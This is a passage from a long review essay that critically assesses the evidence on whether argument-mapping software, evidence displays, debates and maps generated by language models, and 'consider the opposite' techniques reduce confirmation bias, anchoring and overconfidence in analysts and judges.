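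Software can take on some of the analyst's workload by doing the multiplication. BARD, another platform for analysts, uses Bayesian networks to do this.

### Can it cure neglect of probability?

Neglecting probability includes forgetting that a report may be false. Heuer observed that analysts tend to treat a doubtful report as either true or false, and then reason as if no doubt remained. A program that asks for a credibility rating on a six-step scale makes this harder. A terrifying rumour from a poor source gets very little force, however relevant it would be if true. This is probably the strongest argument that Argument Mapper counters probability neglect.

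Credibility affects the score only when it is rated lower than relevance. A report with low relevance has low force whether its credibility is medium or very high.

The other part is ignoring how rare the event is, and the tool does little to prevent this. In the example above, an attack has a 1 in 101 chance before the reports arrive, but Uncharted never prompts the analyst to consider that. She might think of it herself and enter the frontier's peaceful history as evidence against an attack. The "On balance" gate would then compare that history only with the strongest report of an attack, so it would return the same grade after four medium reports as after one, even though the probability would have risen from 3 percent to 45 percent.

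TIACRITIS allows slightly more room for the base rate because it defines an item's relevance as how likely the hypothesis would be if the item were true and were the only evidence. A careful analyst would include the base rate in her answer. With starting odds of 1 to 100, she should answer about 3 percent for each report, so all four would get the bottom grade. A less careful analyst would notice only that the report fits an attack much better than it fits anything else and would choose a high grade, and the program could not detect that she had ignored the base rate.

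In 2020, Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues used a scale in *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* that labels everything from 0 to 50 percent "lacking support". It has five more grades between 50 and 100 percent, and another for certainty. A general would want to know whether the chance of an invasion was 3 percent or 45 percent, but both fall into the same grade. The scale therefore suits a question like "which hypothesis is most likely?" much better than a warning about an improbable disaster, where people are most prone to neglect probability.

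Changing only the base rate in a file would show how much this matters in practice, but nobody seems to have tried it with either program.

### Sixteen analysts and Amelia Earhart

Uncharted's designers held 17 structured interviews with intended users in five organisations. Nine of the interviews were with specialists in analytic methods. Only one group already used argument-mapping software, although the specialists sometimes led sessions in which analysts mapped an issue by hand. Arguments typically had two to five items of evidence for each premise, but analysts occasionally considered 50 to 100 for an important assessment.

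From those numbers, most arguments in these organisations seem to have been of the size at which the working-memory explanation predicts little benefit from a map. The interviewees also said that they often had to make predictions without evidence, in which case a program for weighing evidence has only assumptions to weigh.

Sixteen experienced analysts from eight organisations later evaluated an early version of the tool in workshops. They made an argument about what happened to Amelia Earhart, the American pilot who disappeared over the Pacific in 1937, and then filled in a short questionnaire. All of them thought the tool was easy to use and understand. Ninety-four percent, presumably 15 of the 16, thought it would be useful to them. Three-quarters could see it being widely adopted, and the same proportion said it was consistent with current practice in argument mapping or an improvement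 on it. Some named the automatic calculation as one of its most useful features. The analysts also asked for a way to merge maps and for more control over the detail shown in very large ones.

This is decent evidence that analysts would tolerate the software, which matters because many tools fail at that point, but it doesn't show whether the software reduces bias. The designers did not measure bias before or after the exercise, and no control group worked on the same question with pen and paper. They also could not check accuracy, because nobody knows for certain what happened to Earhart. The designers describe the tool as significantly easier to use than TIACRITIS and Cogent, but they do not report asking the participants to try either.

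The designers acknowledge this gap, and their suggested next steps include an experiment to measure the tool's effect on confirmation bias, conservatism, anchoring and recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest information). The proposed experiment leaves out framing and neglect of probability, though the tool is supposed to address both. The designers say that one obstacle is the shortage of ways to measure bias. That was a fair complaint, though less so by 2017, because Gertner and colleagues had published their test in 2016.

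The experiment does not appear to have happened. Uncharted's list of publications on Argument Mapper has entries for 2014, 2017 and 2020, and none is a test of bias. The 2014 entry is a short paper that named the same five biases, so the claim came before the evaluation. The 2020 entry concerns a different program, for working out a rival state's strategy. Kondo, Sheffield and Wright (2020), in *Strategy Mapper*, report that its users found it usable and met the task performance targets, but do not mention bias.

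Meanwhile, later publications have repeated the claim. In *Introducing Uncharted's Argument Mapper*, Sheffield and Crouch (2019) told potential customers that the tool helps people overcome cognitive biases, while admitting that no critical thinking tool for this kind of work had been widely adopted. *Differential Bias (2022)*, a study of how people perceive one-sided argumentation, cites the 2017 paper for an aid that organises arguments "to better manage cognitive biases", and lists four such biases. This accurately describes what the designers proposed, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding.

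### TIACRITIS and its successors

TIACRITIS (Teaching Intelligence Analysts Critical Thinking Skills) started as classroom software. *TIACRITIS System and Textbook* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2010) describes an exercise on whether the United States would lead the world in wind power within a decade. Students see how the program divides the question into simpler ones, search the web for evidence on each, and rate what they find. By 2011 analysts could also use it on their own hypotheses.

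It prompts the analyst more than Argument Mapper does. For example, it lists ten questions for judging whether a human source is honest, including whether the report serves the source's own goals, whether other evidence contradicts it, and whether the source might be saying what he thinks the analysts want to hear. If analysts ask the same questions about welcome and unwelcome reports, they should find it harder to dismiss only the unwelcome ones. But they can skip the questions. In the worked example from 2011, about a canister of radioactive caesium missing from a warehouse, the analyst rates the warehouse supervisor's testimony "almost certain" without assessing his honesty or eyesight.

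In their 2013 paper, Tecuci and colleagues go through Heuer's list of biases and explain how the program should counter each one. Some of these claims are plausible. Heuer warned that people keep believing things after the evidence for them has collapsed, and the paper gives the example of Curveball, the Iraqi informant whose stories about biological weapons some analysts still accepted after others had discredited him. In TIACRITIS, an analyst who lowers her rating of a source sees the change in every hypothesis that relies on that source. That would help someone who had stopped trusting Curveball but had forgotten how many of her conclusions came from him. It would not have helped the analysts who still trusted him, since they would not have lowered his rating.

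The program also handles missing evidence well. Heuer thought analysts paid too little attention to what they did not know and were too impressed by a few pieces of evidence that agreed. When a hypothesis has several parts, the program shows which of them have no evidence, and the analyst can vary the assumptions about those parts to see how much the conclusion depends on them. According to the paper, ACH lacks this check because its matrix sets evidence directly against each hypothesis, with no argument in between. Saved analyses might also reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easy to foresee. An inquiry could look up what the analysts knew and assumed at the time, instead of relying on memories that the outcome has already altered.

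Tecuci and colleagues' claim about anchoring is much less convincing. Heuer treated anchoring as a bias in estimating probabilities, and they call such biases "either irrelevant or not directly applicable" to their program because its users choose words and never numbers. But anchoring can affect a judgment before any arithmetic is done. Someone who has just heard a colleague call an attack "almost certain" may well choose "very likely" where she would otherwise have chosen "likely". The earlier version of the program also attached a range of percentages to each word, so choosing a word was a rough way of choosing a number.

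Their discussion of converging evidence is also in tension with how their program works. They list the failure to see how separate items reinforce each other among analysts' errors, and say it happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet the program scores a set of favourable items by the strongest one. An analyst who spotted the pattern would have to add it as a separate hypothesis, because the calculation would not find it.

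The 2013 paper supports its claims about TIACRITIS with worked examples and the statement that many civilian, military and intelligence organisations have used the program. The 2010, 2011 and 2013 papers report no measurement of bias in its users. TIACRITIS is therefore less tested than Argument Mapper, which at least has its questionnaire.

Its successor, Cogent, can flag signs of bias in an analysis, such as a failure to look for contrary evidence or to allow for missing evidence. *Co-Arg (2018)* describes a larger system that combines Cogent with suggestions from a crowd of contributors, and explains how CREATE, a research programme of the US intelligence community, planned to test it. Users would choose which of several systems to work with, and judges would score the quality of the reasoning in their reports. This would be more informative than a questionnaire, but people who choose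 different systems may differ in other ways, and a well-reasoned report may still come from a one-sided search. The paper gives no results. By 2020 the group was taking a different approach to the problem of biased analysts, working on software that learns from an expert how to analyse sensor alerts and then does it automatically.

One controlled experiment is relevant to these programs, although it tested a format and not a calculation. Some tools ask analysts to lay out arguments in Toulmin's format, which puts the claim, the evidence and the general rule that connects them in separate places. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues had people use this format to evaluate and communicate the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. It helped with one article but not the other. Participants found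 the structures hard to produce, and their structures varied greatly even though everyone had read the same text. In a program that calculates, that variation would affect the verdict, since two analysts who agreed about every item of evidence could get different grades by connecting the items differently.

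## Experiments that show people a finished map or evidence display

The experiment with Toulmin's format found that people draw different diagrams of the same text. Researchers can avoid this variation by drawing one map and giving it to everybody. Such an experiment tests whether the layout helps people judge reasoning that somebody else has set out, as a manager does when reviewing an analyst's work. It can't test whether drawing the map would have helped the analyst, because the readers never have to look for hidden assumptions or decide what belongs in the boxes.

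### An argument for a border wall

Cullen and Sharma ran the most direct test so far of whether maps reduce confirmation bias. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, they gave people an argument that most of them were inclined to reject. They suspected that readers of prose rarely judge an argument as written. Because working memory is limited, they thought, readers instead judge a rough summary they form as they read, and their existing opinions shape that summary. A map shows readers the argument's structure, which should leave less room for their opinions to shape what they judge.

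The participants were North American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Cullen and Sharma knew from earlier studies that these workers lean liberal, so they chose an argument for a wall along the US border with Mexico, adapted from a magazine essay. Participants first rated, on seven-point scales, how far they supported the wall, how morally bad they thought people on the other side were, how confident they were in their own view, and how happy the idea of the wall made them. They also took a short test of whether people stop to question their first answer. Cullen and Sharma then randomly assigned each person to read the argument either as prose or as a map with the same content, which used colours, lines and shapes to show how the claims fitted together. A comprehension quiz with bonus pay gave everyone a reason to read carefully. Afterwards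 participants repeated the four ratings and judged how intelligent the argument was.

Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but among people who read the map, attitude to the wall did not predict the rating. This difference between the formats was statistically significant, F(1,184) = 11.5, p = .001. If the map made no difference, a result at least that large would turn up about once in a thousand experiments. Opponents who read the map also rated the argument much higher than opponents who read the prose (d = 0.63), which would put the average opponent who read the map above roughly three-quarters of those who read the prose. This estimate is rough because each condition had only about 90 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.20, a small effect, to 1.1, a very large one.

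Opinions about the wall itself changed much less. On the seven-point scale, support among opponents rose by 0.28 after the map and by 0.06 after the prose.

Cullen and Sharma also tested whether people are impressed by a diagram simply because it looks clever. They made a jumbled version by moving the claims around the map without regard to their logical relations, so that it looked much like the real map but no longer contained an argument. The jumbled map did not differ significantly from the prose on any measure. Opponents of the wall gave it an average of 3.6 for intelligence and supporters gave it 4.8, a gap of d = 0.64. This is good evidence that boxes and colours alone did not produce the benefit of the real map. It would be stronger if Cullen and Sharma had reported a direct comparison between the real and jumbled maps. They also don't compare the map with an indented outline, which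 shows structure too and needs no software.

Their main result is promising but hard to rely on. They analysed four ratings, both as final answers and as changes, against three factors and their combinations. That makes several dozen tests, and two or three of them would probably fall below the usual threshold of .05 even if nothing had any effect. The result for intelligence ratings is strong enough to remain significant after correcting for about fifty tests, but some of the others would not remain significant after correcting for two. For example, among people who did badly on the test of questioning their first answers, opponents of the wall who read the map thought less ill of its supporters than opponents who read the prose (p = .03). People who did well on the test showed no such effect. The intelligence rating is also missing from the list of ratings that Cullen and Sharma say they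 set out to analyse.

When a map leads opponents to think better of an argument, they have become fairer only if the argument deserves it. A map that made every argument look good to its opponents would have the same effect, and an experiment with a single argument on a single topic can't distinguish the two. Experimenters would need to test weak arguments as well as strong ones. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes a study that did this. Participants could tell good political arguments from bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their rating about three times as much as its quality did. Nobody seems to have run such a study with maps. If maps make people fairer, they should reduce the effect of agreement and increase the effect of quality.

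The pilot also does not show why the map worked. Cullen and Sharma planned to repeat the experiment while adding to readers' mental workload, which they predicted would reduce or remove the map's advantage. It seems at least as plausible that the load would increase the advantage, since readers with less attention to spare should need the map more. Either result would therefore be hard to interpret.

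The researchers called the work initial research in the report's September 2018 PhilArchive entry and intended to replicate it with other topics. No replication seems to have appeared in the eight years since.

### Displays that sort the evidence

Participants in the border-wall study were members of the public reading about politics. Ten years earlier, Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman had tested a simpler display on trainee US Navy analysts. The display was part of JIGSAW, a Navy program that arranges evidence along a horizontal line, from items that strongly refute a hypothesis to items that strongly support it.

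Chuanromanee and Metoyer, in *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias* (2022), describe Cook and Smallman's experiment. Each participant received a hypothesis and eight items of evidence, each rated from 1 (least supportive) to 7 (most supportive). Participants chose the four items most useful for evaluating the hypothesis and ranked them. Cook and Smallman counted choosing mostly items rated above 4, or ranking those items highest, as confirmation bias. Trainees who saw the items along the line showed less bias than those who saw the same information as text, but both groups were still biased.

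The result is valuable because these participants were much closer to working analysts than online workers are, but it is only indirect evidence about maps. The line shows which way each item points and how strongly, but not the assumptions behind it or how it bears on the other items. The trainees also received the ratings ready-made, so the experiment tested whether people pass over contrary evidence that somebody has already labelled as contrary. An analyst making the line who misread a contrary report as favourable would put it at the wrong end.

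Chuanromanee and Metoyer adapted the task for 540 Mechanical Turk workers, all college graduates. Each worker played an editor at a fictional publisher and received the hypothesis that a book proposal was strong, or that it was weak. They also received eight facts, such as the author's following on social media. The researchers supplied ratings of how far each fact supported the hypothesis. One group saw the facts as text with these ratings, and five groups also saw a graphic. The score was the average rating of the facts people chose, weighted by rank, so a higher score means a stronger lean towards the hypothesis.

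| Display | Average score | Reported "F" against text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.90 | | |
| Colour scale for all the facts | 4.77 | 0.863 | .39 |
| Highlighting of the refuting facts only | 4.54 | 2.48 | .01 |
| Slider showing which way the chosen facts lean | 4.66 | 1.60 | .11 |
| Small bar beside each fact | 5.04 | −0.95 | .35 |
| Radar chart | 4.74 | 1.08 | .28 |

Only highlighting the refuting facts beat the text. The figures in the third column are almost certainly t values. They can't be F values, because F is never negative and one of these figures is. With 178 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.48 gives a p of about .014, which fits the table, whereas an F of 2.48 would give about .12. If they are t values, the effect of highlighting is about a third of a standard deviation. Chuanromanee and Metoyer made five comparisons, so a strict correction would raise the p to about .07.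 The result is suggestive, but another team would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it.

The score is also open to question. Participants had to decide whether the hypothesis was true and say which facts supported their decision. Someone who decides that the proposal is strong and then lists its strengths has done what the task required, and may have weighed the weaknesses beforehand. A high score may therefore partly reflect how many people accepted the hypothesis. Cook and Smallman used a fairer test, asking participants which items were most useful in evaluating the hypothesis.

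Choosing the most informative facts could also raise the score. When the hypothesis was that the proposal was strong, the four facts furthest from the neutral rating of 4 had ratings of 6.40, 6.25, 2.65 and 1.75. These average 4.26, so an unbiased editor who chose them would seem to lean slightly towards the hypothesis. If the ratings in the other version mirrored these, the same editor would average 3.74 there. This could explain part of the gap between the two versions, in which participants averaged 5.09 and 4.46. The two distortions would then cancel out in the table's combined averages, where the text-only score of 4.90 is still well above 4.

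If the benefit of highlighting is real, it probably doesn't depend on a diagram, since an analyst could mark the contrary reports in an ordinary file with a coloured pen. Chuanromanee and Metoyer also class highlighting as a general debiasing strategy that they happened to carry out with graphics. Mapping software does something different, because it colours reasons as well as objections. The closest equivalent in their experiment is the colour scale for all the facts, which did not beat text. A map that coloured only its objections would be easy to test.

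The orientation of a table may matter. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found less confirmation bias when a matrix listed hypotheses in rows, but not when it listed them in columns, as ACH does.

### Better answers without less bias

A display can make people more accurate while leaving them just as biased. Xiong, Lee-Robbins and colleagues, in *Reasoning Affordances with Tables and Bar Charts* (2022), gave 359 online workers invented data on whether cities that banned concealed handguns became safer. In one version the numbers were these:

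| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Some participants saw a table of numbers, some saw the same grid with bars in place of the numbers, and some saw an ordinary bar chart. In one version, crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban and in only 16 percent of the cities without one, so in these data the ban went with less crime. A reader who looked quickly might conclude that the ban failed, because crime rose in most of the cities that had one, but the right comparison is between the proportions. In the other version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the answer.

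The task was hard, and 44.5 percent of people who saw the numbers answered correctly, compared with 38.5 percent of those who saw the bar chart and 26 percent of those who saw the grid of bars. An earlier experiment on 230 people, using data about a skin cream, found a similar advantage for the table, with 55 percent answering correctly compared with 36 to 38 percent for the bars. People who saw numbers were more likely to compare proportions, and about 70 percent of those who did so answered correctly.

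However, no display reduced the bias. In the handgun experiment, people did better when the right answer agreed with their opinion of gun laws. Each step of agreement on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.18, so the odds were about 2.7 times as high at one end of the scale as at the other. This effect did not differ significantly between the table and the bars. In the skin-cream experiment, Xiong and colleagues tried to give participants an opinion by describing the manufacturer as reputable or disreputable. This did not significantly affect how many answered correctly, so the experiment could not show whether the displays differed in reducing bias.

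The bars carried no numbers, so the table may have done better because it had them and not because of its layout. The more useful finding for analysts is that accuracy and bias did not change together. A map could help readers on both sides of a question equally to follow an argument, and they could still disagree as much as before. To show that a map reduces confirmation bias, an experiment therefore has to compare welcome and unwelcome conclusions, as Cullen and Sharma did.

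Xiong and colleagues also summarise earlier attempts to reduce base-rate neglect by replacing tables with diagrams, such as tree diagrams and flowcharts. Most failed, although interactive diagrams did better in some cases. None of these were argument maps, but the results give little reason to expect that a picture of the reasoning will make readers notice a missing base rate.

### Debates written by language models

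An analyst can now get the opposing case from a language model instead of a colleague who disagrees with her. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tested whether this reduces confirmation bias. Their debate program used GPT-4 to invent characters with different professions, who took turns arguing about a topic. Users could add, replace or remove characters. The researchers compared the program with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows extracts for and against a proposal side by side.

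Forty university students used both systems, each on four topics such as abortion or a universal basic income. An eye-tracker recorded how long they looked at text that contradicted their prior opinion, and they rated their opinion before and after reading. In the September 2025 version of the paper, whose conclusions are weaker than those of the 2024 version, Shi and colleagues report no advantage for the debates. Text that contradicted the students' opinions took up 52 percent of their reading time with the debates and 54 percent with the search engine. Opinions shifted slightly with both systems, and the difference between the two shifts was well within chance.

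The likely reason is that the students chose who took part in the debate. On average, they picked nearly one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed, and the students who picked more opponents tended to change their minds more. An analyst who draws her own map can also leave out the other side.

The analysis also favored the debates. The researchers excluded trials in which a student looked at only one side because they had chosen characters only from that side. They then adjusted reading time for the number of characters on each side, which hides the effect of choosing more characters who agree with the student. The debates did no better even though the measure left out the most obvious way to avoid disagreement.

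Shi and colleagues report what they call a buffering effect. Students who scored high on a questionnaire of confirmation bias tendency spent less time on opposing text, and the debate program seemed to weaken this link. The evidence for this effect is weak, with p = .085 for the time spent looking and .15 for the number of looks.

By contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two sides than after hearing from a single adviser, even when they held strong prior beliefs. The two findings are compatible. A debate helped more than a single adviser, who gave participants only one source, but it did not help more than a search engine that already showed both sides. The benefit may come from seeing the opposing case. If so, a plain list of pros and cons would work as well as a debate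 or a map. The COVID-19 study could also measure accuracy because its claims had true answers to check against, whereas Shi and colleagues measured attention and changes of opinion.

Timing may matter too. In one condition of *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants had enough time to decide whether a city should accept a $19 million offer, and worked on their own before they could consult a language model. They ended up with about as many arguments as people who never had the model, but theirs were less one-sided. Some had asked the model whether to accept, and it had replied with pros and cons. However, only 15 of the 48 people in this group became less one-sided while they had access to the model, and people can copy a contrary argument into an answer without giving it weight.

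### Maps drawn by language models

*Graphionale*, published in August 2026, comes closest to testing whether a map helps people catch somebody else's mistakes. The maps in its main experiment showed objections as well as support, unlike those in its early interviews. A language model drew each map and wrote a text version with the same content, using headings and bullet points. This text is a much fairer comparison for the map than a solid block of prose would be.

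The 204 online participants each answered fifteen questions. Some got verbal logic puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, and others got visual pattern puzzles. They gave an answer, read the model's reasoning as a map or as text, and could then change their answer. The model's reasoning supported a wrong answer on five of the questions.

On the verbal puzzles, people with maps accepted the model's wrong answer 14 percentage points less often than people with text, and rejected it and found the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit appeared only on the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. This pattern fits the working-memory explanation. The results also fit the idea that maps help colleagues to criticise an argument, because participants found more errors without taking more time.

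The gain was smaller when the researchers also counted the questions on which the model was right. Across all the hard verbal questions, the share on which people rightly accepted or rejected the reasoning rose by about 6 points, which could be chance (p = .064). Maps gave the most protection from wrong reasoning to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but across the two kinds of puzzle they also made these people more likely to reject correct reasoning. Maps may therefore work partly by making careful readers more suspicious in general, which could lead analysts to reject some true conclusions along with false ones.

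On the visual puzzles, the maps made people reject correct reasoning more often, by 19 points, and correct the model's errors less often, by 23 points. The researchers attribute this to readers having to check abstract statements in boxes against details in a picture. An analyst who maps an argument about satellite photographs could face the same difficulty, and would do well to keep the photographs next to the map.

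People's preferences were the opposite of their performance. For the verbal puzzles, participants given maps found the format less satisfying and harder to use than participants given text did. For the visual puzzles, participants given maps were more satisfied than those given text, and they spent less time on each question (28 seconds against 37). Because people can like a display that makes their judgment worse, these results weaken the evidence from Uncharted's questionnaire, in which all sixteen analysts thought Argument Mapper was easy to use.

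The puzzles had definite answers and were not political, so the experiment measured undue trust in a machine, not confirmation bias. An analyst weighing reports about a border has no definite answer to check against and often favours one hypothesis. The finding that maps exposed errors in verbal reasoning should carry over to some extent, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with conclusions that participants wanted to believe.

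*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer chat system that draws an argument map beside each of a language model's answers. Readers can add or remove reasons, or change the confidence assigned to a reason, and the program recalculates the support for the conclusion. So far the researchers have tested only whether drawing maps makes the model's answers less accurate, and found that it generally does not. They plan to study whether the maps help people spot planted errors.

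Their own demonstration suggests also testing whether people edit a map to justify what they already want to do. A researcher asks whether to accept her fourth request that month to review a paper, and the map gives 40 percent support for accepting. She raises the confidence that she has the capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, and support rises to 52 percent. The model then keeps her change and drops an objection about her other commitments, which brings support to 63 percent. She may well be right about her workload, but somebody who just wanted to say yes could have made the same edit, and the finished map would have appeared to justify that choice.

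## Experiments on listing reasons against one's first judgment

In the *Glassbox* demonstration, support for accepting the review request rose once the map no longer included an objection about other commitments. Psychologists have long tested the opposite step, asking people to come up with reasons against what they are inclined to think. This is the "con" half of an argument map without the diagram. Participants wrote their reasons down, spoke them aloud or just thought about them, so the results can show whether contrary reasons help, but not whether a map adds anything to a written list.

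### Overconfidence

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are too sure of their answers because they think of reasons supporting them and neglect reasons against them. They gave 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and excluded five who did not give usable probabilities. Everyone first answered ten questions in the ordinary way and stated the probability that each answer was right. For the next ten, they had to fill in a table of reasons for and against each answer before choosing, and rate the strength of each reason.

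On the ordinary questions, people were right 62.9 percent of the time but 72.0 percent confident on average, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With the table, they were right 66.9 percent of the time and 69.7 percent confident, which reduced overconfidence to 2.8 points. However, nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from the rise in correct answers, which could be due to chance (t = 1.65).

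A second experiment, the one Arkes and Kajdasz describe, tested which reasons had helped. Two hundred people each answered thirty ordinary questions and then thirty more. For the second thirty, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and stated their confidence. Calibration error in the table below is the average squared gap between people's confidence and how often they were right, so zero is perfect.

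| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | With reasons | Calibration error without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | .020 | .018 |
| One against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | .015 | .009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | .012 | .006 |

The only significant change was the fall in calibration error among people who wrote a reason against their answer, and most of their overconfidence remained. Calibration error fell by the same amount, .006, among people who wrote one reason for and one against, so the figures hardly support a contrast between the two groups. Koriat and colleagues were nevertheless surprised that writing both reasons had no significant effect. A real difference between the groups would count against argument maps, which include both kinds of reason. There is still some reason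 to doubt balanced lists, because a further 44 people who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing did not improve either.

When people wrote one supporting reason and one contrary reason, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. On a map, an objection like that would sit beneath the supporting reason, and nothing would challenge the contention directly. Analysts could avoid this by always looking for at least one objection to the contention that is unrelated to the reasons already on the map.

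People also gave little weight to the contrary reasons they had written. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of .56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer (.03) or against the chosen one (.00). Koriat and colleagues think that listing contrary reasons made people less confident in general, while their confidence in one answer compared with another still followed the supporting evidence. Similarly, an analyst who maps many objections could become less confident overall but still judge each answer by the evidence for it.

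The experiment may have worked by suggestion. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, proposed that the successful remedies for overconfidence may have hinted to people how to change their answers without improving their sense of how much they knew. Asking someone why she might be wrong is a fairly strong hint to lower her stated confidence. This could be tested with easy questions, on which people are often underconfident. If the request is only a hint, it should make their calibration worse.

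### Considering the opposite

A hint alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce other biases. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) again studied how people read the same evidence and each find support for their own view. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite", reduced the bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

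A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result. People who expect to meet an extravert tend to ask questions that an extravert would find easy to answer, and considering the opposite made their questions less one-sided. The two experiments together had 150 participants. They tested biased interpretation and biased search, the two forms of confirmation bias that matter most before an analyst starts weighing the evidence.

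Mapping software could easily include the instruction by prompting analysts, before they rate a report's credibility, to consider whether they would trust the same source if it had reported the opposite. This might have helped the Army analysts who attributed contrary reports to enemy deception. But analysts could use the same question just as easily without mapping software.

### Why a number is hard to shake off

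Warnings also fail to reduce anchoring on a number. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes earlier work in which neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning about the bias and its direction reduced the effect. Even absurd numbers can act as anchors, as when people gave higher estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age after considering whether it was more or less than 140.

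Mussweiler and Strack explain this by selective accessibility. On their account, someone who is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks tests the idea that it costs about 40,000, and so recalls facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. When she then makes her own estimate, these facts come to mind most easily and pull it towards 40,000. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, an earlier paper by Strack and Mussweiler, supported this account with three studies. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* also cites a finding that people who had compared car prices with a high anchor were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars. However, Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not reproduce that result, which makes the account less secure.

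If an anchoring number biases judgment by crowding out facts that point away from it, listing reasons against the number should help by bringing those facts back to mind. This should work even when the number is arbitrary, because an analyst could still map the missing facts. Argument maps may therefore help more against irrelevant anchors than their layout alone suggests.

In a 1999 experiment summarised by Mussweiler and colleagues, Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson tested whether an arbitrary number would influence people's estimates. Participants said whether the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election was higher or lower than the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that chance. The digits influenced the estimates of people who had listed no reasons, or a reason that fitted the number, but had no significant effect on those who had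 listed a reason pointing the other way.

### Sixty car experts

Mussweiler and colleagues then took the idea to garages and dealerships. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He gave the car's age and mileage, let the expert inspect it, and said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks or, to other experts, 5,000. An independent expert had put its price at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. With half of the 60 mechanics and dealers, the experimenter added that a friend thought his figure too high (or too low) and asked what argued against it. These were the average estimates:

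| Price suggested | No reasons requested | Reasons against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons removed two-thirds of the bias. The remaining gap of 347 marks was not clearly different from zero, but with 15 experts in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The experiment is some of the best evidence for the method because the participants were experienced, had the car in front of them and thought they might get a repair job.

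Only the experts who gave reasons heard that the friend thought the price was wrong, and in which direction, so his opinion alone could have moved their estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that, among experts who heard the high price, those who gave more arguments tended to make lower estimates (r = −.39). This is weak support, because the correlation narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test. Among experts who heard the low price, the correlation was −.23, although their theory predicts a positive one.

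In a second study, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election. They first compared each chance with a figure of 20 or 80 percent, which they were told came from a device like a wheel of fortune. One group then listed three reasons why the events would happen, another listed three reasons why they would not, and a third listed none.

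Students who gave no reasons made estimates 0.76 standard deviations higher after seeing the figure 80 than after seeing 20. This gap was 0.77 among students who argued that the events would happen and 0.41 among those who argued that they would not, but the three gaps did not differ significantly. Giving reasons shifted estimates up or down by about half a standard deviation, whichever figure the student had seen.

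Contrary reasons therefore seem to work by shifting the estimate away from the anchor, which corrects it only if the shift is about as large as the anchor's effect. In this study the shift was larger, and students who saw 80 and argued against the event ended up 0.38 standard deviations below students who saw 20 and argued for it. That figure is rough, with only about ten students in each group, but it illustrates a danger Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge, that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgment.

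This is a problem for argument maps, which collect reasons on both sides. If the reasons for and against are about equally strong, they may cancel out and leave most of the anchor's effect in place. No participant in either study listed both kinds of reasons. An analyst who knows which number might have influenced her can argue against it specifically, but a balanced map may do little for one who doesn't know.

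### Reasons for and against, tried on judges

In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) sent Swedish professional and lay judges a short case about a witness to an assault who had recently served a prison sentence for weapons offences. The judges had to say how far the conviction damaged his credibility. Some first listed reasons why it would and reasons why it would not.

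Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 21 percent of those who had written reasons thought the conviction damaged his credibility at least somewhat, compared with 24 percent of those who had not. Among the 372 lay judges, the figures were 39 and 37 percent. Zenker and colleagues put the probability that writing reasons made professional judges take the conviction less seriously at 87 percent, which they call weak evidence, and found no benefit for lay judges.

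Even the small difference among professionals may come from who replied. Only 96 of the 239 had received the version that asked for reasons, and the researchers left out people who received it but wrote none. The judges who remained may have been more careful to begin with. There was also little bias to remove, since most judges in every group gave the conviction no weight.

### Asking for too many reasons

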